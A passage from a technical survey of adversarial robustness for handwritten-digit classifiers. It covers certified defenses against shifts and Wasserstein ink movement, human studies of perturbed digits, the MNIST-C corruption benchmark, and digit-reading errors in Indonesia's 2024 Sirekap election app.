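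A valid certificate has to cover this interpolation error. In 2020, Fischer, Baader and Vechev introduced a method that bounds the error's L2 size and uses a further round of smoothing to make the classifier also robust to pixel changes of that size. This would be hard for the sharp line, because pixel noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 and a 99% vote covers an L2 change of only 0.58. Blurring the digit beforehand helps, because softer strokes produce a smaller error.

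An alternative is to smooth over pixels only and check closely spaced transformations. Moving the two-pixel-wide bar by t pixels changes the image by 6.3t in L2 norm. If the classifier has a certified radius of 0.58 at each checked position, positions 0.18 pixels apart leave no gaps, and 33 checks cover all shifts of up to 3 pixels left or right. Li and colleagues' system TSS (2021) does roughly this for rotations, using a bound on how much the image can change between neighbouring angles.

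*Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* calls all smoothing methods of this kind unsound because they may declare an image robust when it isn't. The term is harsh, since the user sets the probability of that error in advance. The practical drawback is that the guarantee applies to the voting classifier, which has to run the network many times for each digit. DeepG's guarantee is certain and covers the original network, but smoothing works for networks too large for a verifier.

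### Why a tiny Wasserstein ball defeats intervals

Changes limited by transport cost are even harder to verify. In a digit with 100 units of ink, a Wasserstein ball of radius 0.01 is large enough to move all the ink from any one pixel to a blank neighbour. The ball allows only one such move, but interval bounds limit each pixel separately, so they also include images in which all of these pixels change at once.

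If no stroke is more than two pixels wide, every ink pixel has a blank neighbour, so the box contains a completely blank image. The boxes of all such digits contain this same image, and a classifier assigns it only one class. Intervals can therefore certify such digits from at most one of the ten classes at a radius where the attacker can move a single pixel. Tighter bounds inside the network would not help, because the box would still contain the blank image.

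### Writing a change as flows

The remedy of Levine and Feizi is to describe the change by its flows, the amounts of ink that pass between horizontally or vertically adjacent pixels. A flow is negative if the ink goes left or up. Each pixel then changes by

flow in from the left + flow in from above − flow out to the right − flow out below.

Any ink that leaves one pixel enters another, so the total stays the same. In the earlier example, three pixels holding 0.6, 0.4 and 0 became 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The flows are 0.2 from the first pixel to the second and 0.2 from the second to the third. Their absolute values add up to 0.4, which is also the transport cost.

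This holds in general if the cost of a move is its city-block distance, the number of horizontal and vertical steps. Any transport plan can be turned into flows between adjacent pixels by sending each parcel of ink along a shortest path. A parcel of size m that travels k steps adds at most mk to the total flow, so the smallest total flow is no larger than the smallest transport cost. Conversely, any set of flows splits into paths from pixels that lose ink to pixels that gain it, plus loops that don't change the image. Moving the ink along these paths gives a transport plan whose cost is at most the total flow, so the two minimums are equal.

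In a single row of pixels, only one set of flows turns one image into another, but in two dimensions many sets do, because ink can circulate around a square of four pixels without changing the image. The proof needs only the smallest set.

### Laplace noise and the radius for a 99% vote

Levine and Feizi add independent Laplace noise with standard deviation σ to all 1,512 flows, apply the flows to the digit, and let the network vote over many such copies. Laplace noise has a density proportional to exp(−√2|z|/σ), which suits a limit on the sum of absolute flows. Shifting one flow by d changes this density by a factor of at most exp(√2|d|/σ). If an attacker's flows add up to ρ, the factors multiply to at most

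exp(√2ρ/σ).

No digit's share of the votes can rise or fall by more than this factor. If the leading digit has a share p, the worst case divides p by the factor and multiplies the remaining 1 − p by it. The leader is still ahead if

ρ ≤ σ · ln(p / (1 − p)) / (2√2).

For a 99% vote, ln 99 is 4.60 and the radius is 1.62σ in city-block distance. The attack of Wong and colleagues uses straight-line distance, which can be shorter by a factor of √2, so the certified radius for that distance is 1.15σ.

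This formula gives a smaller radius than can be proved. The votes must still add up to 100% after the attack, so the leading digit stays ahead as long as the other digits' combined share is below one half. Starting from 1%, that share can grow by a factor of up to 50. Setting exp(√2ρ/σ) = 50 gives a straight-line radius of 1.96σ, which is 70% larger than the formula's radius for the same classifier and votes.

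### Certified radii beside attack radii

The table gives Levine and Feizi's MNIST results. The median certified radius is the largest radius at which at least half of the test digits have a correct, certified answer. The last column comes from adding the noise to pixels instead of flows and converting the resulting L1 certificate.

| Noise σ | Accuracy, flow noise | Median radius, flow noise | Median radius, pixel noise |
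|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 98.71% | 0.0101 | 0.0062 |
| 0.01 | 97.98% | 0.0132 | 0.0053 |
| 0.02 | 93.99% | 0.0095 | 0.0030 |
| 0.05 | 74.22% | 0 | 0 |

The best median radius, 0.0132, allows an attacker to move the ink of about one and a third full pixels by one place in a digit with 100 units of ink. The tighter formula would raise it to about 0.023. At σ = 0.005, the number of copies limits the radius, and more copies would have certified a larger one. With 10,000 copies and 95% confidence, even a unanimous vote proves only that the true share is above 99.97%, which gives a radius of 0.0101.

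Flow noise does less harm than pixel noise because much of it cancels. In a square of k by k pixels, independent pixel noise adds a variance of k²σ² to the total ink. Flows inside the square move ink around without changing that total, so only flows across its border count, and they add 4kσ². For a 10 by 10 square, the variances are 100σ² and 40σ². For a single pixel, flow noise is stronger, at 4σ² compared with σ². The cancellation therefore helps a network that recognises digits by which larger regions contain ink.

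Levine and Feizi also ran the projected Sinkhorn attack on their smoothed classifier. The median radius at which it succeeded was about 100 times the median certified radius. The true gap is probably smaller, because that attack later proved weak. On an ordinary network, the improved attack of Hu and colleagues succeeded at less than a third of the radius that the original attack needed. If it reduced the radius by the same factor on the smoothed classifier, the median attack radius would still be about 30 times the median certified radius.

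The smoothed classifier resisted the attack better than an ordinary network, a network that rounds its pixels, and a network trained for L-infinity robustness. It did worse against larger changes than the adversarially trained network of Wong and colleagues. The ranking means little now that an exact attack has broken that network. The certified radii are much smaller, but no later attack can invalidate them.

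### Verifying a network in terms of flows

Wegel and colleagues use flows to verify an ordinary network without voting. Because the step from flows to pixels and the first step of a typical network are both linear, the program can merge them into a new first layer whose inputs are flows. Any verifier for L1 balls can then check the merged network, and the radius it certifies is a Wasserstein radius for the original network.

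For a linear score, the weight of a flow in the merged layer is the difference between the weights of the two pixels it connects. If the total flow is limited, the score can fall by at most that limit times the largest such difference. The bar classifier described earlier has weights of 0.1 and −0.1 on two columns and gives the bar, with its 40 units of ink, a score of 2. Neighbouring weights differ by at most 0.1, so an attacker needs at least 20 units of work, or 0.5 per unit of ink, to bring the score to zero. This bound is exact, because sliding the bar by half a pixel takes 20 units of work and brings the score to zero.

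The L1 ball of flows contains some impossible images, since a flow can take more ink from a pixel than the pixel holds. Wegel and colleagues exclude these by requiring every pixel to stay at or above zero, which raised the certified radius of one linear classifier by a factor of about 1.6. With this requirement and an exact verifier, the certified radius is the true radius in city-block distance. With an approximate verifier, it also depends on the reference image from which the program measures its flows. None of the six reference images they tried was best for every digit, so they keep the largest radius for each digit.

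On 100 MNIST digits, a network with three fully connected layers had certified radii about four times as large as those from Wasserstein smoothing, at a similar accuracy of around 98%. Wegel and colleagues do not claim that their method is better in general, and the tighter formula for smoothing would remove almost half of this advantage. Their bounds also loosen quickly as a network gets deeper, while the smoothing formula does not depend on the network.

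### Sets defined by a generator

Some changes to handwriting have no formula, such as a different pen or an unsteady hand. Wong and Kolter, two of the three people behind the first Wasserstein attack, proposed in 2020 to learn the allowed changes from pairs of original and altered images. A generator G takes a digit x and a short code z and draws an altered digit. The perturbation set contains everything it can draw from codes up to a chosen size:

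{ G(x, z) : ‖z‖₂ ≤ r }.

If the generator is a neural network, a verifier can treat it as extra layers in front of the classifier, as with brightness and contrast. It then searches over the generator's input code, which may contain only a few numbers. The bounds must also pass through the generator's layers, and they can loosen at each one. Smoothing over random codes avoids this, but the guarantee then covers only the voting classifier.

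A proof of this kind covers only the images that the generator can produce from codes of size r or less. It applies to real handwriting only if those images include every change that matters. If the generator's training data had no slanted 7s, those images may include none, and a classifier with perfect certified accuracy could still misclassify slanted 7s. Comparing generated images with held-out pairs of images can test this coverage, but only for changes like those in the pairs.

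The generator's drawings never match real altered digits exactly. Suppose each real altered digit lies within an L2 distance of 0.5 of some drawing in the set. The proof then covers the real digits only if the classifier also withstands every pixel change of L2 size up to 0.5 around each drawing. The proof needs a similar margin around the original digit, because the generator may not reproduce it exactly from any code.

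The opposite error is a generator that produces too wide a range of changes. If a code of size r can turn a 4 into a 9, a correct classifier will fail the test. The radius also has no unit such as degrees or pixels, and retraining the generator changes which images fall within a given radius. Two certified accuracies at the same r are therefore comparable only if they come from the same generator.

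## What people see and what corrupted digits show

Every attack and proof relies on the assumption that the altered image still shows the original digit. If a change turns a 4 into a 9, a good classifier should change its answer, but the new answer counts as an error in the standard tests. Only people can say which digit an altered image shows, so several groups of researchers have asked them. Other groups test classifiers on damage that no attacker has chosen, such as blur, shifts and stray lines. They apply it to the test digits and count how many a classifier still gets right.

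### Small pixel changes that people read as another digit

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, ran three online studies with 399 participants in the United States. Each participant labeled 25 images, choosing from ten labels. One group saw unaltered images, another saw images altered to fool a network, and a third saw images altered by a similar amount, but to mislead people as well. No participant saw both an altered image and its original.

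Only the L0 study used MNIST, with 75 test digits. The attack on the network changed an average of 4.9% of the pixels (about 38). To mislead people, a member of the team changed 4.5% of the pixels (about 35) by hand. The table shows how often participants chose the original label.

| Images and size of change | Unaltered | Altered to fool the network | Altered to mislead people too |
|---|---|---|---|
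| MNIST, under 5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 size 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity size 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

Participants who saw the hand-edited digits rated their confidence at 4.19 out of 5, compared with 4.47 for unaltered digits, so they evidently saw a clear but different digit. Confidence fell to about 3 on the photographs, many of which were probably just hard to recognise. The limit of 0.1 is also more than three times the usual radius for CIFAR-10.

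Two digits can therefore look different even when the L0 distance between them is small. Sharif and colleagues also argue that images can look alike when the distance is large, but they base this on earlier rotation and shift experiments, not on tests with their own participants. In the examples they cite, a slightly rotated and shifted photograph still shows the same animal, although at least 3,010 of its 3,072 colour values have changed.

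The hand-edited digits also had to change the network's answer, so in some cases the network may have read the new digit correctly.

### When people first notice a change

Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, measured how strong a change to an image must be before people notice it. Participants pressed a key to strengthen a change to a photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat until they could just notice a difference. Of 68 participants, 42 passed the attention checks.

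Two changes to the cat image give the clearest result. Each altered the red value of 288 pixels by an equal amount, but one scattered those pixels over the image and the other placed them around the eyes. The median participant noticed the scattered change at a strength of 62, on a scale of 0 to 255, and the change around the eyes at 37. No pixel norm can account for this difference, because at equal strength the two changes have the same size in every pixel norm.

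The shape of a change also affected how easily participants noticed it. They noticed a shift towards mid-grey at an average strength of 9.9 when it covered every pixel of the panda image, but at 6.5 when it covered only a central square, a ninth of the image. Sen and colleagues suspect that the square's edge made the change easier to see, which would also apply to patches.

Structural similarity and distances between a network's internal features also fitted the data poorly. The L3 norm, which adds up the cubes of the changes and takes the cube root, fitted best. Sen and colleagues also rejected the earth mover's (Wasserstein) distance, but their formula uses a one-dimensional distance, so it may not measure how far ink moves across an image.

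In *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019), 20 people picked the images most similar to a given traffic sign or CIFAR-10 photograph, and their choices likewise differed from the L1 ranking. Neither study used digits, and visibility is the wrong test for digits because people can still read a 7 with an obvious blot in the corner.

### Attacks that change the digit but not the answer

Most attacks try to make a classifier change its answer when it should not. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) introduced the opposite, the invariance-based adversarial example, in which the image's content changes but the classifier's answer does not.

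Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, built such examples inside the per-pixel balls for MNIST. Their L0 attack needs no access to the classifier and has three steps:

1. It rotates, shifts, shears and resizes training images of other digits, and keeps the result closest to the original image.
2. It marks the pixels where the two images differ by more than half of full brightness and groups them into regions.
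3. It copies different combinations of these regions into the original, and a generative model picks the combination that looks most like the new digit.

In one example, the original is an 8 and the closest transformed digit is a 3. The two differ in three regions, but changing only one of these regions is enough to produce a 3. The simpler L-infinity attack blends the original towards another digit and stops changing each pixel when it reaches the limit.

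Forty people then each labelled 100 images, half of them unaltered. Tramèr and colleagues counted an attack as successful if at least 70% of the people chose the same new digit.

| Change | Automated attack | Edited by hand |
|---|---|---|
| L0, median of 25 pixels | 55% | not listed |
| L-infinity, 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| L-infinity, 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

The automated results come from 100 test digits. For the L0 attack, the paper lists 55 successes, 34 images that kept their old label and 18 without agreement. These add up to 107, so at least one of the counts must be wrong.

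The next table shows how often classifiers agreed with people on the successful automated examples. The adversarial training used PGD. ABS and Binary ABS, from Schott and colleagues, classify a digit by redrawing it.

| Classifier | L0 | L-infinity, 0.3 | L-infinity, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| L-infinity training at 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| L2 training | 27% | 5% | 19% |
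| ABS | 58% | 14% | 18% |
| Binary ABS | 47% | 0% | 8% |

The ordinary network agreed with people most often in every column. Its 33% agreement at 0.3 shows that these images are difficult for any MNIST classifier, and that column apparently includes only 21 images. Agreement is higher at 0.4 because a larger change is more likely to alter a classifier's answer.

Tramèr and colleagues also trained networks at L-infinity radii from 0 to 0.4. Agreement with people fell as the radius grew. Even networks trained at radii below 0.1 agreed with people less than an undefended network did, so the fall is not limited to radii that are obviously too large.

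### Certificates for balls that contain other digits

One network in the tests had a proven accuracy of 87% at an L-infinity radius of 0.4. On the 100 automated examples at that radius, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people 63% of the time (60% in the paper's introduction). On 50 hand-edited examples, it agreed with people 12% of the time.

The proof is correct, but the ball it covers can contain images of other digits, for which the guaranteed answer is wrong.

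The problem also occurs at the standard radius of 0.3, where the automated attack changed how most people read 21 of 100 digits. A classifier that agreed with people on those images would score at most 79% in the standard test, give or take about 8 points of sampling error. Interval-trained networks have a certified accuracy of about 94% at this radius, so for at least roughly 15% of test digits, such a network must give the original label to an altered image that most people read differently.

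Rounding each pixel to 0 or 1 deletes a faint stroke of brightness 0.3 on a blank background, even though a person can see it plainly. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) shows a 1 and a 4 that become identical after rounding. L-infinity training can produce similar thresholds in a network's first layer.

This does not hurt ordinary test accuracy, because MNIST contains shortcuts. Tramèr and colleagues point out that the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8, and remains so under L-infinity changes of 0.4. The number of bright pixels doesn't make a digit an 8, but MNIST digits are so tidy and well centred that the test set rarely reveals when a classifier relies on it.

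Training on rotated and shifted digits as well as pixel changes brought networks' answers closer to people's. But networks trained against large pixel changes still agreed with people less often than the ordinary network did.

Another remedy is to train on the invariance examples themselves. Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, generated 500 of them with the automated attack and asked ten people to label them. The attack's own labels proved unreliable. An ordinary network retrained with these labels fell to 7.9% accuracy on unaltered digits, compared with 95.0% when retrained with the human labels.

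| Training | Unaltered | PGD, L-infinity 0.3 | Agreement with people on hand-made examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| PGD | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| PGD and invariance examples together | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Combined training recovered more than half of the lost agreement but lowered the score under PGD by about 10 points. The two columns on the right are based on about 100 images each. The 99.9% is also suspiciously high, since Mądry and colleagues reached 99.2% with the same design.

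### When a structured change makes a new digit

A consistent test would compare the classifier's answer with the digit that most people see in the altered image, whatever the original label was. If people see a new digit, a classifier that keeps the old label is wrong. If they cannot agree on a digit, no answer is wrong, and the test should leave the image out or accept a refusal to answer. For example, *Controversial stimuli* (2019) describes images made so that one MNIST network detects a 7 and another a 3, and many of these images look meaningless to people.

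How far a structured change can go before it alters the digit depends on the type of change. A shift leaves the digit the same as long as its ink stays in the image. A half turn changes a 6 into a 9, so the correct label becomes "9", but a 0 or an 8 keeps its label. The grid experiments rotate digits by at most 30 degrees, which is far less than a half turn.

Covering or redrawing part of a digit is more likely to change which digit people see. For example, removing the left strokes of an 8 leaves a 3. The median successful L0 change was 25 pixels, the same number as in a 5 by 5 patch, although those pixels need not fit inside one square. Some failures Chiang and colleagues recorded under patch attacks may therefore be correct readings of a new digit.

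People often need to see very little of a digit to recognise it. In *AttentionMNIST*, 382 participants uncovered small parts of an image until they recognised the character, and for numerals they needed 11.3% of the image area on average. The participants chose which parts to uncover, however, and an attacker who chooses which parts to hide can do much more harm with the same area.

Limits on moving ink have the same problem. Closing the top of an open 4 to make a 9 takes perhaps 5 full pixels of ink. If the digit contains 100 full pixels of ink and those 5 move an average of 5 pixels each, the Wasserstein distance is 0.25, half the radius of 0.5 common in Wasserstein experiments.

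Tramèr and colleagues prove that no simple measure can avoid this completely. If a distance always placed two images of the same digit closer together than images of different digits, anyone could classify digits perfectly by keeping one example of each digit and matching each new image to the nearest example. Finding such a distance is therefore as hard as recognising digits, for structured measures as well as pixel norms. Sharif and colleagues suggest setting a separate limit for each image, but note that doing so on a large scale would need an automatic method.

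### Fifteen corruptions of MNIST

In *MNIST-C* (2019), Mu and Gilmer applied 15 kinds of corruption to the MNIST test digits. They adapted the idea from *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), which did the same for photographs. They began with 31 corruptions and kept a varied set that lowers accuracy without changing which digit the image shows. They checked the digits by eye and did not run a study with participants.

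The table compares an ordinary network, a network trained with PGD in the L-infinity ball, and ABS.

| Corruption | Effect on the image | Ordinary | L-infinity training | ABS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 99.22% | 98.40% | 98.99% |
| Shear | slants the digit | 97.68% | 97.02% | 97.50% |
| Scale | changes its size | 96.01% | 85.93% | 86.19% |
| Rotate | turns it | 93.73% | 91.51% | 91.66% |
| Translate | shifts it | 56.33% | 53.75% | 50.24% |
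| Glass blur | shuffles nearby pixels | 94.01% | 93.93% | 90.63% |
| Motion blur | smears along a line | 93.67% | 93.53% | 82.45% |
| Shot noise | adds random grain | 98.26% | 98.05% | 97.34% |
| Impulse noise | turns random pixels black or white | 95.20% | 57.47% | 97.10% |
| Brightness | brightens the image | 97.32% | 44.64% | 98.08% |
| Fog | adds an uneven haze | 91.68% | 65.21% | 52.14% |
| Stripe | inverts a central vertical stripe | 91.47% | 62.54% | 24.39% |
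| Spatter | covers small areas with blots | 97.76% | 96.00% | 95.20% |
| Dotted line | draws a dotted line | 98.09% | 93.15% | 98.46% |
| Zigzag | draws a zigzag | 91.79% | 70.09% | 96.19% |
| Canny edges | keeps only the outlines of strokes | 67.17% | 79.76% | 62.81% |

Average accuracy over the 15 corruptions was 90.7% for the ordinary network, 78.8% for the L-infinity-trained one and 81.4% for ABS. Mu and Gilmer report slightly higher averages because theirs include the unaltered digits.

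Five corruptions (brightness, impulse noise, stripe, fog and zigzag) account for almost all of the L-infinity network's deficit. All five can change pixels by more than 0.3, enough to cross the thresholds that L-infinity training tends to produce. Mu and Gilmer also blame thresholding. This explanation is plausible but not certain, because the two networks differ in design as well as training. A second PGD-trained network did even worse on brightness, at 10.36%, but better on stripe, at 80.20%.

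The L-infinity network was about as accurate as the ordinary one on sheared, rotated, shifted and blurred digits, though both did badly on the shifted ones. Engstrom and colleagues' ordinary network was still 89.80% accurate under the worst shift of up to 3 pixels, so the shifts in MNIST-C are probably larger.

Mu and Gilmer also report a relative error, which divides a network's loss of accuracy on each corruption by the ordinary network's loss and averages the ratios. The L-infinity network's relative error is 449%. Brightness alone accounts for more than two-fifths of that, because the ordinary network lost only 1.9 points on brightness, which makes the ratio 28.

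They also trained the ordinary network on 30 of the 31 corruptions and tested it on the one left out. Average accuracy on the benchmark rose by only about 1.5 points. Accuracy on shifts rose from 56.33% to 87.39%, but accuracy on the stripe fell from 91.47% to 75.36%. Training on all 31 brought the average to about 97.5%. The paper gives no separate results for the 16 extra corruptions, which include plain lines.

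### What average error says about the worst case

Testing on a fixed set of corrupted images avoids a common source of false confidence. The test does not search for images that fool the network, so the network cannot appear robust merely because misleading gradients caused the search to fail.

Low accuracy on corrupted digits also limits worst-case accuracy. The L-infinity network classifies 44.64% of brightened digits correctly, so its accuracy can be no higher than that against an attacker who can brighten digits in the same way.

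High accuracy on corrupted digits proves little about accuracy against an attacker, as the gap between random and worst-case rotations and shifts showed. If an attacker could choose the most harmful of the 15 corrupted versions of each digit, the ordinary network's accuracy would be at most 56.33%, its accuracy on shifted digits. It would be about 20% if failures on different corruptions were unrelated. The published averages don't rule out 0%, because the error rates add up to more than 100%. Counting the digits that the network classifies correctly in all 15 versions would give the actual figure without any new attack.

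An average across corruptions also depends on the severity and weight of each one. MNIST-C gives the inverted stripe the same weight as a small rotation, although rotation is far more common in handwriting.

### Later corruption tests

The "MNIST-C" scores in *RECAP* (2026) cannot be compared with those of Mu and Gilmer, because *RECAP* uses the name for a different set that includes snow and frost corruptions and has five levels of severity.

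*Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (2022) tested randomised smoothing on the original 15 corruptions, with pixel noise of standard deviation 0.25. On brightened digits, accuracy ranged from 63.1% to 98.1% across seven training methods. The paper's own method had the best average certified radius over all the corruptions, but only 64.5% accuracy on brightened digits. The certificates cover only small pixel changes made after the corruption.

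Changing a classifier's design can also make it more robust. *Encoding Robust Topological Signatures for Hyperdimensional Computing* (2026) describes a classifier that uses the shape of the strokes, such as whether they form loops. It was less accurate than a convolutional network on unaltered digits but more accurate under several corruptions. *The attentive reconstruction of objects facilitates robust object recognition* tested a model that repeatedly redraws the digit to filter out irrelevant marks. People also misread some of the same corrupted digits from MNIST-C, and they tended to make the same confusions as the model.

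Tests on other scripts suggest that accuracy on clean characters is a poor guide to accuracy on damaged ones. In *Barnamala* (2026), two classifiers for Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, both exceeded 99.7% accuracy on clean characters. On blurred characters, the first scored 97.0% and the second 37.6%. With added noise, the first scored 54.7% and the second 66.9%. *uTHCD-C* (2026) compared nine networks on handwritten Tamil. One was more than 97% accurate on clean characters but had about two and a half times the corruption error of the best network.

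Small gains need statistical checks. *Confusion-Adaptive Margin Learning for Handwritten Letter Recognition* (2026) tested a new training method on letters with thicker or thinner strokes, rotations, shifts, blur and noise. The method beat ordinary training in seven of ten conditions, but none of the differences was significant after a correction for multiple comparisons.

### A digit reader in Indonesia's 2024 election

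In February 2024, Indonesia's election commission used an app called Sirekap to photograph handwritten vote tallies and convert them into numbers. According to Rest of World (2024), the app's developers trained it on MNIST and on handwriting samples they had gathered themselves.

*KPU admits Sirekap app inaccurately reads vote data* (Reliubun, 2024) describes a polling station where the app showed 112 votes for one presidential ticket as 222. Rumah Pemilu's *KPU Acknowledges Mistake in Sirekap Data Conversion* reports that the commission's chair spoke of wrong conversions at 2,325 stations. A commissioner later gave a figure of 1,223 out of 586,646 stations, or 0.2%, according to a report on APSN (2024), a site that reposts regional news. Independent monitors found errors at about 19,000 stations, or about 2.3% of the country's more than 820,000, according to Rumah Pemilu's *JagaSuara 2024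 Finds Sirekap Counting Errors in 19 Thousand TPS*.

An expert witness put the app's accuracy at 99%, according to the Constitutional Court of Indonesia's *IT Expert Reveals Three Sources of Sirekap Issues* (2024). He blamed some errors on differences in handwriting, such as 4s with open and closed tops. If 99% were the accuracy for single digits and errors were independent, about 9% of forms with three three-digit totals would contain a mistake. The reported rates are much lower. The 99% may refer to something else, staff may have corrected some mistakes, or mistakes may cluster on the same forms. The misread 112 fits the last explanation, since both 1s became 2s, which might happen if the app misread one person's 1s the same way each time.

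The Jakarta Post's *New vote counting platform criticized over data errors* (2024) reports totals that exceeded the number of registered voters at a station. A simple check could have flagged these errors without better digit recognition. The newspaper's *Sirekap data delayed for synchronization, KPU says* (2024) reports that unclear photographs also caused problems. None of these accounts breaks down the misread digits by cause, so the share due to handwriting, blur or poor lighting is unknown.
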